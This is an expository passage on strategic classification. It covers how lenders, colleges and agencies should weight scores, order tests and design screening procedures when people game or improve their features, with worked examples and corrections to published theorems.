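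In Ball's two-feature example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each feature equals quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. Gaming ability is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second. Solving the model's equations gives the following weights.

| What the lender sees and can promise | First feature | Second feature |
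|---|---|---|
| Both features, nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Both features, no promise | 0.338 | 0.285 |
| Only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 |
| Both features, lender commits to its rule | 0.332 | 0.262 |

A lender who could see the features behind the score would weight them 0.335 and 0.289. The score thus overweights the first feature and underweights the second, where gaming ability is more unequal. A lender who can commit to its own rule does not need to balance one feature against the other, so it lowers both weights. Ball proves that this holds generally when the features' errors are independent. The average agent then also spends less on gaming than under a score, although people who are very good at gaming may prefer the score.

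In this example, the score recovers only about 1% of the accuracy lost to gaming, and full commitment recovers only about 5%. Ball proves that a score beats full disclosure for almost any combination of features, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is in practice.

Unexpectedly, a score may underweight a feature because it is accurate. An accurate feature earns a heavy weight, which attracts gaming, and a small cut to that weight then does more good than the same cut to a light one. The accurate feature still gets more weight than an inaccurate one that is equally open to gaming, but less than the data would justify once agents have gamed it.

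Ball also considers random scores. Lotteries can help a principal with a pass-fail decision when the scale is short, but they do not help here. Among scores whose average is a linear function of the features, the best one contains no randomness. The effect of keeping the formula secret is unclear. Secrecy may discourage everyone from gaming, but if people form different beliefs about the formula, their gaming will differ in one more way.

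Both papers restrict the principal to straight-line rules. Ball shows that if gaming ability varies enough, a rule that rewards only two exact values of a feature and punishes all others can be more accurate than any straight-line rule. No lender would use such a rule, since it requires people to control their features perfectly.

A principal might prefer weights that give agents no incentive to game. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) takes this approach, listing each gaming action with its cost per unit and its effect on every signal, and allowing only weights under which no action earns more than it costs. If a faked point on one signal costs 0.3 and affects nothing else, that signal's weight can be at most 0.3. The method requires each action's cost per unit to be constant. In the scholarship example, the first faked points cost almost nothing,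 so any positive weight attracts some gaming.

### Weights that make people better

If agents respond to a score by improving, the principal has a reason to encourage a larger response. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) study a planner who wants to raise the average quality of a whole population, including the people who score badly. One of their examples is an insurer that wants safer roads. A driver's safety depends on many habits, but the insurer can see only a few, such as how sharply the car accelerates and brakes.

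In the model, quality is a weighted sum of an agent's features, and every change in a feature is real. The planner publishes a score that can use only the visible features. The best linear score gives each visible feature its weight in true quality, with all the weights scaled up as far as the planner's limit on rewards allows. Agents change their features in the direction that the score rewards, and a step of a given length raises quality most when that direction matches the quality weights. The best score doesn't depend on the distribution of agents' starting points, so a planner that knows the quality weights needs no data about the population.

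Taken literally, the model implies that an agent facing a linear score either does nothing or improves without limit, because the cost of a change is proportional to its length. If the cost instead grows with the square of the length, agents improve by finite amounts in proportion to the weights, and the best direction stays the same as long as every feature is equally costly to improve.

The result does not carry over to pass-fail tests. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, with numbers added here, French and Spanish count equally towards quality. No applicant knows any Spanish, and their French runs evenly from 0 to 100. To pass, each will learn up to ten points of one language or, because studying the two together saves effort, up to about seven points of both. A pass mark of 10 in Spanish alone gets everyone to learn ten points. A pass mark on the sum of the two languages matches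 the quality weights, but only the 14% of applicants who start just below it learn anything, and the average total rises by only one point. Unlike a graded score, which gives everyone the same reason to improve, a pass mark motivates only people within reach of it, so the planner has to consider where people start.

Finding the best pass-fail rule of this kind requires finding where the population is dense, and many versions of that problem are computationally hard. Haghtalab and colleagues give an efficient method that achieves at least about a quarter of the largest possible gain, if the population is spread smoothly and there is a good tool for finding dense regions.

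They also show that a reward equal to an agent's quality can be too small. Suppose crossing a certain line raises quality by 0.1, and each unit of movement costs 1. A reward of 0.1 moves only the agents within 0.1 of the line, while a reward of 1 moves everyone within 1 unit. A planner who values quality and ignores the agents' effort would choose the larger reward. By contrast, for a principal who wants accurate estimates from gamed data, the natural weight is too large.

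### The two answers in one example

Suppose the college now looks at two features, a supervised maths test and a portfolio that applicants prepare at home. Performance at college is 0.6 times maths skill plus 0.8 times portfolio skill. The two skills are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10.

In the first case, a college wants to predict performance, and applicants can game the portfolio but not the supervised test. The tutors and costs are the same as before. Maths keeps its weight of 0.6. The portfolio's weight b should minimise (0.8 − b)² + b⁴, which gives 0.52 if the college can commit and 0.59 if it cannot.

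Now suppose applicants can raise either mark only by becoming more skilled, and the college wants to raise performance. A weight of 1 on a mark leads each applicant to gain ten points in the skill it measures, and a weight of 0.5 leads to a gain of five. The squares of the two weights can add up to at most 1. The best weights are then 0.6 and 0.8.

| | Maths | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, portfolio gamed, college can commit | 0.60 | 0.52 |
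| Predict, portfolio gamed, college cannot commit | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Raise performance, applicants improve | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The portfolio gets less weight than maths in the first row and more in the last. Using the wrong row gives worse results in either case. If applicants game the portfolio, a weight of 0.8 produces a typical error of 6.4 points, compared with 3.9 at 0.52. If they improve, a weight of 0.52 raises average performance by 7.8 points, compared with ten at 0.8. Most of that shortfall comes from the smaller total reward. Equal weights of 0.71, which use the full reward, would raise performance by 9.9 points, so a college that is unsure of the exact proportions loses little.

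In this example, a college whose applicants only improve could use 0.6 and 0.8 for prediction too, because the two features make up the whole of performance. The best weights for prediction and improvement can differ when the college cannot see something that affects performance. Suppose performance also includes 0.5 times persistence, which is hidden from the college. Persistence has the same standard deviation as the other features, a correlation of 0.6 with maths and none with the portfolio. The best predictive weight on maths rises to 0.9, because a good maths mark is also a sign of persistence. But learning more maths does not make an applicant more persistent, so the best weights for raising performance are still 0.6 and 0.8. The predictive weights, scaled down to the same total reward, would produce only 2% less improvement. If all the weight were on a feature that predicts performance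 but does not affect it, such as the number of books at home, there would be no improvement.

The planner therefore faces the causal problem that Miller and colleagues described. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) first estimates the causal weights and then chooses the rule that maximises outcomes, using students' college grades as an example. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) treats raising outcomes, predicting them and estimating the causal weights as separate goals. To raise outcomes, it publishes a different rule to each of several groups, and each rule rewards one feature. If the college scored one group only on maths and another only on the portfolio, performance would rise by six points in the first group and eight in the second, so the college should weight maths and the portfolio in the ratio six to eight. This kind of experiment also accounts for some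 features being harder to improve than others, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues assume all are equally hard. It would also reveal gaming, because marks would rise without a rise in performance, but when agents can choose between gaming and improving, there may be no weights that make them improve.

Both kinds of principal have to announce a rule before agents act, but they have different incentives to change it afterwards. A principal who wants accurate estimates will always want to give gamed data more weight once the scores are in. A planner who cares only about quality neither gains nor loses by changing the weights after people have improved, so agents have to trust that the score will count. If the planner also wants to pick the best applicants, it has a reason to switch to the predictive weights, which in the example with persistence means raising the weight on maths from 0.6 to 0.9.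 Applicants who expected this would shift effort from the portfolio to maths, even though an hour spent on the portfolio improves their performance more.

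## How an agent gets through two tests

A weighted score lets strength in one feature make up for weakness in another. Many principals instead set separate requirements and accept only agents who meet all of them. Whether they check the requirements together or one at a time can change how much an agent has to do to pass.

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares two procedures. Under simultaneous testing, the agent presents one set of attributes, which must pass every test. Under fixed-order testing, the agent takes the tests one after another, knows the order in advance, and can change its attributes before each test. Each test's result depends only on the attributes the agent has when taking it.

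An agent facing two tests in a fixed order can use a one-step strategy, moving once to attributes that pass both tests and staying there. It can also use a two-step strategy, moving to pass the first test and then moving again to pass the second, even if it would no longer pass the first. Cohen and colleagues call this zig-zagging. Because the one-step strategy remains available, fixed-order testing never costs the agent more than simultaneous testing, provided that keeping the same attributes for the second test costs nothing extra.

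### A worked example

Qiu and Shan describe a biotech company that wants a senior scientist with some management experience and especially strong scientific experience. The company worries that a candidate with too much management experience really wants to be a manager, or is losing technical skill. Let x1 stand for management experience and x2 for scientific experience. The main example in *Sequential Strategic Screening* then supplies suitable numbers:

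- Test A requires 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 1.
- Test B requires x1 ≥ 1.

The tests here are also the company's real criteria. Positions are measured relative to the agent's current experience, so the agent starts at (0, 0), where it fails both tests. For now, the cost of a move is its straight-line distance.

If the company runs both tests together, the nearest point that passes is (1, 1), where the two boundary lines meet. Getting there costs √2, or about 1.414.

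Suppose instead that the company applies test A to the CV and test B at a later interview. The candidate can look like a scientist on the CV and more like a manager at the interview. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the candidate moves to (0, 0.25) for test A and then to (1, 0.25) for test B, at a total cost of 1.25. At the second point, 4x2 − 3x1 is −2, below the 1 that test A requires, but the candidate has already passed test A. A slightly different path has the lowest possible cost, 1.24.

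| Procedure and strategy | Path from (0, 0) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| A first, nearest passing point each time | (−0.12, 0.16), then (1, 0.16) | 1.32 |
| A first, the illustration above | (0, 0.25), then (1, 0.25) | 1.25 |
| A first, cheapest | (0.093, 0.32), then (1, 0.32) | 1.24 |
| B first, nearest passing point each time | (1, 0), then (0.52, 0.64) | 1.8 |
| B first, cheapest | (1, 1), then no move | 1.414 |

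The agent saves about 12% when test A comes first and nothing when test B does. With A first, the path that saves the most ends at a point that fails test A, so the agent would be unqualified even if both changes were real.

A saving of 12% can decide whether an agent tries to pass. At a cost rate of 0.75, the two-step path costs 0.93, which is less than passing is worth, but the move to (1, 1) costs 1.06, which is more. So this agent passes if the company tests A first, but gives up under either of the other procedures.

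The same distances also affect fairness between groups. Cohen and colleagues imagine two groups that start at (0, 0), one able to move up to 1.25 and the other up to 1.414. Under simultaneous testing, only the second group can pass. With A first, both can pass, because 1.25 is enough for the two-step path, though a group that could move only 1.2 would still fail. Cohen and colleagues mistakenly say that only the second group can pass under fixed-order testing too.

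An agent needs to know both tests and their order to find the lowest-cost path. One that knows only the next test might go to the nearest point that passes it. With A first, this costs 1.32, because the agent sheds a little management experience before test A and has to regain it for test B. That is 0.08 more than the lowest-cost path but still less than the cost of passing both tests together. With B first, going to the nearest passing point each time costs 1.8, so an agent that doesn't plan ahead can also lose from fixed-order testing. Cohen and colleagues note that the loss from not planning can grow without limit as the number of tests grows. Planning is computationally easy when each test has a straight boundary and costs are convex, because standard optimisation methods can then find the lowest-cost path through any number of tests.

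### The reflection argument

We can see why 1.24 is the minimum with A first by reflecting the start, (0, 0), in A's boundary line. The reflection is (−0.24, 0.32). Every point on the line is equally far from the start and the reflection, so a path from the start to the line and on to B is the same length as a path from the reflection through the same point to B.

The shortest route from the reflection to B is a horizontal line of length 1.24, which crosses A's boundary at (0.093, 0.32). By the triangle inequality, no other stopping point on the boundary gives a shorter route. Stopping further inside A's pass region doesn't help either, because points there are closer to the reflection than to the start. The real path through such a point is therefore longer than the reflected one, which is at least 1.24.

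The reflection also shows why the two-step strategy beats the one-step strategy. The corner (1, 1) lies on A's boundary, so it is √2 from both the start and the reflection. The reflection, the corner and the point (1, 0.32) form a right triangle. The one-step cost is the length of its longest side, and the two-step cost is the length of one of its shorter sides. Qiu and Shan give this geometric version of the argument and compare the agent's path to a beam of light bouncing off a mirror, which also takes the shortest route.

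If B comes first, the reflection of the start is (2, 0), and the straight route from there to A is 1.4 long. But that route ends at (1.16, 1.12) without touching B's boundary, so no real path matches it. The agent's best option is to go to the corner, a distance of 1.414.

Cohen and colleagues reach the same answer by algebra and give a formula for the cost. Let θ be the angle of the wedge of attributes that meet both criteria, which is about 53° here. Let d be the distance from the start to the first test's boundary, and p the distance from the nearest point on that boundary to the corner. If θ is below 90° and tan θ is at most p/d, the cheapest path costs

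d cos θ + p sin θ.

With A first, d is 0.2 and p is 1.4, so the cost is 0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.24. If tan θ is greater than p/d, the agent goes straight to the corner at a cost of √(d² + p²). This happens with B first, because d and p are both 1 and tan θ is about 1.33.

The formula applies to agents that fail the first test and would still fail the second after moving to the nearest point that passes the first. An agent that already passes the first test only has to move to the nearest point that passes the second. If the nearest point that passes the first test also passes the second, moving there is enough.

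### How much two steps can save

The saving grows as the criteria conflict more sharply. Cohen and colleagues prove that the ratio of the simultaneous cost to the fixed-order cost has no upper limit. Their construction fits another example from Qiu and Shan, in which an academic department is hiring a researcher. Every committee member wants a competent candidate, but one prefers ambitious research plans and another prefers cautious ones. Either of these two members can veto the appointment.

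Let x1 be competence and x2 be ambition, where negative values of x2 mean caution. The first member requires x1/γ + x2 ≥ 1, and the second requires x1/γ − x2 ≥ 1. Here γ is the amount of competence needed to make up for one unit of the wrong attitude. A candidate again starts at (0, 0).

If both members interview the candidate together, he has to satisfy both inequalities. Adding them gives x1 ≥ γ, so passing costs γ. If they interview him separately, he can appear bold to the first, at (0, 1), and then cautious to the second, at (0, −1). These two moves cost 1 + 2 = 3 however large γ is, and the lowest-cost path costs slightly less.

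| γ | Angle θ | Cost together | Cheapest cost one at a time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37° | 3 | 2.47 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 11° | 10 | 2.95 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.1° | 100 | 3.00 | 33 |

For any fixed angle θ below 90°, however, the reflection argument implies that the ratio can never exceed 1/sin θ. Agents that initially only just pass the first test reach this limit. In the biotech example the limit is 1.25, and an agent at (−⅓, 0) reaches it because it moves a distance of 1.67 if the company tests both together and 1.33 if it tests A first. At 30°, the two-step strategy can get agents through from up to twice as far from the corner as a one-step strategy can. Very large ratios therefore require criteria that almost contradict each other.

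### When two steps never help

A two-step strategy saves effort only if moving to pass the second test can make the agent fail the first. After passing test A, the agent takes the shortest route to B, perpendicular to B's boundary. If θ is at least 90°, this move does not lower its result on A, so it ends at a point that passes both tests, which it could have reached directly with no more effort. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when effort is measured as straight-line distance and θ is at least 90°, each agent needs the same effort under fixed-order testing as under simultaneous testing.

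Separate minimum marks in maths and writing form an angle of 90°, since learning maths does not lower a writing mark. A criterion can also set a maximum. For example, a racing stable might require a jockey to have a riding skill of at least 70 and weigh at most 55 kilograms. The angle is again 90°, so the order of the tests makes no difference.

A test is monotone if raising a feature never turns a pass into a fail. Cohen and colleagues show a related result for any number of tests and features: if every test is monotone and an agent initially fails them all, zig-zagging saves nothing. They add that this extends to agents that already pass some of the tests. With two features and two straight boundaries, the result is a special case of the 90° rule, because monotone tests give no feature a negative weight, and two such tests always form an angle of at least 90°.

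Test A in the biotech example is not monotone, since more management experience can turn a pass into a fail. Cohen and colleagues give other cases in which a stronger qualification can hurt an applicant. Someone who reports an income of $3 million a year and asks for a $100,000 mortgage may raise suspicion of fraud, and employers sometimes reject people as overqualified.

A penalty for having too much does not by itself make two steps worthwhile. Suppose a lender looks only at income and requires at least $40,000 and at most $1 million. An applicant below the range only has to reach $40,000 to satisfy both requirements. Qiu and Shan prove that the order of the tests never matters when there is only one attribute. It can matter only if there are at least two attributes and the criteria call for changes in different directions.

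### What the agent pays for

Measuring cost by straight-line distance assumes that a unit of each feature costs the same to change, and the angle between the criteria depends on this assumption. For example, Qiu and Shan discuss bank rules that require core capital of at least 3% of total assets and a liquidity ratio of at least 1. Each dollar of liquid assets that a bank adds to its balance sheet therefore raises the capital it needs by three cents. If a dollar of capital cost the same to add as a dollar of liquid assets, the angle would be about 88°, and passing the tests one at a time would save less than 0.1% compared with passing them together. If capital cost a hundred times as much, measuring both features in units of cost would give an angle of about 18°, and passing the tests one at a time could cost less than a third as much as passing them together.

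Costs can even create a conflict between monotone tests. Suppose an agent has to show an extra unit of money in one account on Monday and in another on Tuesday, so both tests favour more money. If raising new money is expensive and transfers are cheap, the agent can show much of the same money twice by moving it between the accounts. For example, if changing the two balances by a and b costs √(a² + b² + 1.8ab), it is cheap to raise one balance while lowering the other. Satisfying both tests at the same time then costs 1.95, but satisfying them in turn costs only 1.22.

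This is a counterexample to the monotonicity theorem as Cohen and colleagues state it. They allow any cost that is a norm, a general kind of distance that includes the cost used here. In their proof, they assume that cancelling a fall in one of the agent's features always lowers the cost of a move. That is true of straight-line distance, but not when a fall in one feature offsets part of the cost of a rise in another.

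When effort is measured by distance, one long move also takes as much effort as two short ones that cover the same distance in the same direction. If effort instead grows with the square of the distance, a gap between tests helps even when the criteria do not conflict. For example, a student may need one more unit in both maths and writing. Making both changes at once takes an effort of 1² + 1² = 2. If the maths test comes first, the student can add the unit of maths and half a unit of writing before it, then the other half unit of writing before the second test. The total effort is then 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the student ends up able to pass both tests.

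The results for two-step strategies also assume that the agent's total cost is the cost of the first move plus the cost of the second, measured from where the first one ended. Qiu and Shan argue that this is reasonable for a job candidate, who can't contradict his CV at the interview and so has to start from the impression it gave. They also argue that a candidate can't recover the effort he spends on an interview, and that a bank usually pays transaction costs when it adjusts its balance sheet.

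The assumption fails when the agent can reverse a change and get its money back. Qiu and Shan give the example of an agent that buys equipment for the first test and sells it afterwards. They rule this out by assuming that two moves together cost at least as much as the first alone. With a full refund, the agent would end up paying only for the last test. In the biotech example, the total would be 1 with A first and 0.2 with B first. Putting B first, which saved nothing before, would now be much cheaper, at least for an agent that could afford to pay 1 up front.

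Refunds may be smaller in practice because the test itself can affect prices. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* that when a decision rule makes a feature valuable, people who want to pass create demand for it, and competition sets its price if it is for sale. If many agents bought the same equipment before one test and sold it before the next, they would probably buy at a high price and sell at a low one.

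Other changes last for only one test. An applicant who pays someone to write an essay gets no help from it at the interview. Qiu and Shan mention a way to model this, in which each appearance has its own cost, measured from the agent's true attributes. In the biotech example, the cost would be 0.2 for test A and 1 for test B, a total of 1.2 in either order. But an agent that presents the same false attributes at both tests would incur the cost twice, so separate tests can also be harder to pass than a joint one. If an agent has to fake one unit of maths and one of writing, the total cost is 2 with separate tests and 1.414 with a joint test.

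In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) assume that gaming effort counts towards only one test, while improvement carries over to the next, though some of it fades. Without fading, someone who starts ten points short of the same mark on two successive tests would have to either fake ten points twice or learn them once. Gaming and improving therefore take different amounts of effort over a series of tests, even if each point takes the same effort, so agents who game and agents who improve may respond differently to the same procedure.

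## Ordering two tests when the agent can only game them

Qiu and Shan prove that when a principal must reject every unqualified agent, and agents cannot communicate with the principal before the tests, the best procedure is to give two stringent tests one after the other, in an order that everyone knows, rather than give both at once or keep the order secret. This is true even though a fixed order makes the tests easier to game. An agent can satisfy one test, forget about it and then satisfy the other.

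### Why every procedure needs stringent tests

The biotech company's criteria were 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 1 (criterion A) and x1 ≥ 1 (criterion B), where x1 is management experience and x2 is scientific experience. Candidates now start with many different combinations of the two. Passing is worth 1 and faking costs 1 per unit, so nobody fakes more than one unit.

If the company used its criteria as its tests, a candidate at (0.5, 6) would get the job by faking half a unit of management experience. He passes test A before and after the change, so this works whether the company gives the tests together, in a fixed order or in a random order. Qiu and Shan prove that every procedure that keeps out all unqualified agents needs stringent tests, meaning that the attributes that pass both tests make up only part of the qualified region.

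As with a single pass mark, the obvious remedy is to raise each requirement by as much as agents can fake. Test B becomes x1 ≥ 2. Test A becomes 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 6, because one unit of faking can add up to 5 to the left side. Cohen and colleagues prove that no unqualified candidate can pass both raised tests. Such a candidate fails at least one of the original criteria, and reaching the raised version of that criterion would take more than one unit of faking by any route.

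Most qualified candidates can still get in. Someone at (1, 6) only just meets the management criterion, but he can pass by faking one unit. But a candidate at (1, 1), the corner of the qualified region, meets both criteria exactly, and the boundaries of the raised tests meet at (2, 3), which is 2.24 units away. He gives up, and the company loses a qualified scientist.

### What a fixed order gives back

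The raised tests keep out every unqualified candidate in either order, so a procedure that makes the tests easier to pass can only help qualified candidates. Take a candidate at (1, 2.25), who passes the raised test A without faking. If the company gives test A first, he shows his true experience and then fakes one unit of management experience for test B, at a cost of 1, which is just worth it. If the company gives both tests together, he has to reach (2, 3) at a cost of 1.25, so he gives up.

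The size of this gain depends on the angle θ between the criteria. The following calculation uses Qiu and Shan's description of who gets in and assumes that starting points are spread evenly.

Draw a circle of radius 1/η around the point where the raised boundaries meet. The circle just touches the boundary of each criterion. Under simultaneous testing, the qualified agents who fail are those in the tip of the wedge, between the circle and the corner of the qualified region. The corner, the two touching points and the centre of the circle form a kite. In units of 1/η², the kite has an area of cot(θ/2), and the slice of the circle inside it has an area of (π − θ)/2. The lost area is therefore

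cot(θ/2) − (π − θ)/2.

For angles up to 90°, a fixed order also admits agents outside the circle whose two-step path costs no more than 1. They and their neighbours inside the circle fill a smaller kite with an area of cot θ, of which the circle already covers π/2 − θ. The fixed order therefore recovers

cot θ − (π/2 − θ).

| Angle between the criteria | Qualified area lost, tests together | Qualified area lost, fixed order | Share of the loss recovered |
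|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.685 | 0.631 | 8% |
| 45° | 1.236 | 1.022 | 17% |
| 30° | 2.423 | 1.738 | 28% |

The recovered share rises towards one half as the angle shrinks to zero, so with these tests a fixed order never recovers more than half of the loss. The cost of faking matters more than the order. Halving it lets agents move twice as far and makes every area in the table four times as large.

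Both orders recover the same area but help different candidates. The candidate at (1, 2.25), for example, gets in only if test A comes first. When starting points are not spread evenly, the company should choose the order that helps more candidates.

Qiu and Shan extend the advantage over simultaneous testing to many other cost functions. The main conditions are that the cost of a move depends only on the change and grows in proportion to it, that an intermediate stop never lowers the total cost, and that two moves together never cost less than the first alone.

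### Why a random order does no better

A principal could also toss a coin to decide which test comes first. It can tell the agent which test he has just taken or keep this secret until the end. A qualified candidate at (1.1, 2.4), for example, already passes the raised test A. He is 0.9 units from the boundary of test B and 1.08 units from the point where the two boundaries meet.

| Procedure | What the candidate does | Chance of acceptance |
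|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Waits, then fakes 0.9 units for B | 1 |
| B, then A | Gives up, since the cheapest route costs 1.08 | 0 |
| Coin toss, revealed after the first test | Waits, and fakes 0.9 units only if A came first | ½ |
| Coin toss, never revealed | Gives up | 0 |
| Both together | Gives up, since passing costs 1.08 | 0 |

When the company never reveals the toss, faking 0.9 units for the second test would succeed only half the time, so it isn't worthwhile. With a fair toss and an angle of at least 30°, no agent benefits from a two-step strategy. The company then accepts the same agents as it would under simultaneous testing, so the "tests together" column in the area table also applies to the secret toss.

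Qiu and Shan call one procedure more stringent than another if, with the same tests, it accepts a smaller set of agents or accepts them with a lower probability. By this definition, a random order is more stringent than a fixed order, and keeping the toss secret makes it more stringent still.

This ranking does not determine which procedure is best, because the principal can choose different tests for each one. A more stringent procedure can keep out unqualified agents even with tests that would let them through if given in a fixed order. This gives the principal a wider choice of tests, but Qiu and Shan show that the gain from that choice never exceeds the loss from the harder procedure. The argument has two steps, one for each kind of coin toss.

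Revealing the toss does not give the principal a wider choice of tests, because any pair that is safe under the revealed toss is also safe in both fixed orders. Suppose an agent starts by passing one of the tests and could get through in some fixed order. Under the revealed toss, he would have some chance of acceptance, either by waiting to see whether the test he already passes came first or by preparing for the other test if he needed to. Since the pair accepts no unqualified agents under the revealed toss, he must be qualified. Agents who start by failing both tests but could get through lie inside a convex area whose extreme points are qualified. The qualified region is also convex, so it contains all of these agents.

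The principal can then do at least as well by tossing the coin in advance and announcing the order before the agent does anything. Any agent the original procedure would have accepted can use the same strategy, and he never wastes effort on the wrong order. Tossing a coin between two fixed orders gives the average of their results. If one order accepts 70% of qualified agents and the other accepts 60%, an even toss accepts 65%, so the principal should use the better order. This is Qiu and Shan's Lemma 1.

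### Tests that are safe only when the order is secret

When the principal never reveals the toss, it has more tests to choose from. In the biotech example, the company could tilt both raised boundaries inwards by about 8° around the point (2, 3), so that test A becomes x2 − x1 ≥ 1 and test B becomes 7x1 − x2 ≥ 11. The attributes that pass both tests would then form a narrower wedge inside the old one. Under a fair secret toss, every successful candidate moves to that wedge in one step, so nobody unqualified gets in.

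The same tests fail when they are given in a fixed order. A candidate at (1.81, 1.6) narrowly misses criterion A, with a score of 0.97 instead of 1. He already passes the tilted test B, so if that test comes first, he can then pass the tilted test A for 0.86, although he is unqualified. This happens because tilting the boundary of test A moved part of it closer to unqualified candidates.

Qiu and Shan's Lemma 2 repairs this by keeping one tilted test and replacing the other with a test parallel to the company's own criterion, through the same corner point. The tilted test comes first and the parallel one second. This gives two fixed orders:

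- the tilted test B, then 4x2 − 3x1 ≥ 6
- the tilted test A, then x1 ≥ 2

The candidate at (1.81, 1.6) now needs slightly more than one unit to pass in the first order and about 1.4 units in the second, so he fails both. Qiu and Shan show that the repair keeps out every unqualified agent, and that a toss between the two repaired orders accepts every qualified agent at least as often as the secret toss did. The better of the two orders is again at least as good as the toss.

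Together, the two lemmas show that for any distribution of starting points, some fixed order is best among sequential procedures. They do not identify that order or its tests, because both depend on where agents start. At 90° or more, the advantage over the other procedures can be zero.

### When a tilted test beats a raised one

Cohen and colleagues claimed in their Theorem 4.4 that raising every requirement by the distance agents can fake is the best defence, for simultaneous tests and for tests in a fixed order. Qiu and Shan confirm this for simultaneous tests but show that it is wrong for a fixed order. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues chose each test separately, as if it had to keep out unqualified agents by itself. But in a fixed order, the principal can rely on the second test to stop agents who would pass the first.

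The counterexample starts with a test whose boundary runs through the corner where the criteria meet and the corner where the raised tests meet. In the biotech example, this boundary is the line through (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the test requires 2x1 − x2 ≥ 1. The company then gives the raised test A. We can call this sequence the tilted procedure, and the raised test A followed by the raised test B the raised procedure.

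The tilted procedure is safe because its first boundary acts as a mirror between the two criteria. A candidate who fails criterion A is more than one unit from the raised test A, so he cannot pass. A candidate who fails only criterion B must first cross the tilted boundary. His mirror image in that boundary fails criterion A, so it is more than one unit from the raised test A. By the reflection argument, his own route is at least that long, so he cannot pass either.

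These are the lowest costs for three qualified candidates. A candidate gets in if the cost is at most 1.

| Candidate (x1, x2) | Both raised tests together | Raised procedure | Tilted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.24 | 2.20 | 1 |
| (1, 2.25) | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 6) | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |

The tilted procedure accepts everyone near the corner but rejects strong scientists who have only a little management experience, so which procedure is better depends on how many candidates are near the corner. Suppose qualified candidates are spread evenly over the part of the qualified region within a certain distance of (1, 1). The company would wrongly reject the following shares of them:

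| Distance covered | Both raised tests together | Raised procedure | Tilted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 48% | 42% | 0% |
| 4 units | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| 8 units | 3.0% | 2.7% | 26% |

If all the candidates are close to the borderline on both criteria, the tilted procedure makes no errors, while the raised procedure rejects two in five qualified candidates. If the candidates are widely spread, the raised procedure is far better. The error in Theorem 4.4 therefore matters most when all the candidates are borderline, which may happen when an earlier round has removed everyone else.

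The example also shows why "stringent" has to describe a pair of tests. The tilted test by itself accepts some people who fail criterion B, so it is not stricter than that criterion. It is stricter than the company's real requirements only when combined with the raised test A.

### Letting agents choose between procedures

Each procedure accepts the agents the other misses. Qiu and Shan prove that a principal who offers both can reach the first best for any distribution, accepting every qualified agent and nobody else. The agent first sends a message about his attributes, and the principal then assigns him to one of the two procedures. Economists call this message cheap talk because sending it doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff and the principal can't check it.

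Lying does no harm here because an unqualified candidate cannot pass either procedure, whatever he reports. The candidate at (1, 1) wants the tilted procedure because it is the only one he can pass, and the candidate at (1, 6) wants the raised one for the same reason. Some candidates could pass both and may lie to get the one that is easier for them, but they are qualified anyway. The company could even let each candidate pick a procedure instead of asking about attributes.

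Without any message, the company could put every candidate through both procedures and accept those who pass either, but this would double the testing. Qiu and Shan suggest that a chatbot could ask the question in advance, which would make personalised testing cheap. In practice, it may be harder to explain why two applicants for the same job face different tests.

The principal needs no message if its tests reveal the exact attributes the agent presents, rather than only a pass or a fail. Qiu and Shan describe a procedure that reaches the first best in this case whenever the qualified region is convex. Attributes count as safe if they are qualified and at least 1/η from the edge of the qualified region.

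1. The principal rejects anyone whose first result is unqualified, and accepts anyone whose first result is safe.
2. Anyone in between takes a second test. If he is within 1/η of the safe attributes, he has to reach them.
3. If he is further away, he has to move 1/η closer to them.

The candidate at (1, 1) presents his true attributes and then has to move one unit closer to the safe region, which costs exactly 1. An unqualified candidate at (0.9, 1) would first have to fake 0.1 units to look qualified before he could copy him. His total cost would be 1.1, so he doesn't try.

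Under this procedure, every qualified candidate who starts more than one unit from the safe region gives up the whole value of the job to get it. These candidates end up no better off than if the company had rejected them, and the result depends on their taking part anyway. The company can't fix this by slightly lowering the cost of the second test, because at a cost of 0.95 instead of 1, unqualified candidates within 0.05 units of the qualified region could pass without spending more than the job is worth. The menu of two procedures is less demanding, because only candidates on the very edge of the qualified region have to give up the job's whole value.

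Qiu and Shan also ask when one test, given once, is enough if it can accept any set of attributes, not only those on one side of a straight line. Such a test can reach the first best exactly when the qualified region is the convex hull of a union of discs of radius 1/η, which means that it has no corner sharper than a circle of that size. A circle of at least that radius meets this condition, as does a large rectangle with suitably rounded corners. A wedge fails because its tip is too far from any attributes that the principal can safely accept. The principal might therefore ask whether its criteria really have sharp corners. If the company does not want someone who only just meets both requirements, it can round off the corner and use a single test without losing anyone it wants.

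### Who should choose the order

Separate agencies often run separate tests, and the agent may be free to choose which agency to approach first. Qiu and Shan compare independent agencies with a joint agency that controls the order. Each independent agency sets its own test, aiming to accept as many agents as possible who meet its criterion and none who fail it.

One of the paper's examples is a stylised merger review in the United States. A firm first has to persuade the Securities and Exchange Commission that the merger will be profitable for investors, and then the Federal Trade Commission that cost savings will outweigh any increase in market power. Market power raises profits, so the two criteria conflict. The firm has reason to exaggerate the benefits for investors at the first agency and play down the effect on prices at the second, although it can't openly contradict its earlier filings.

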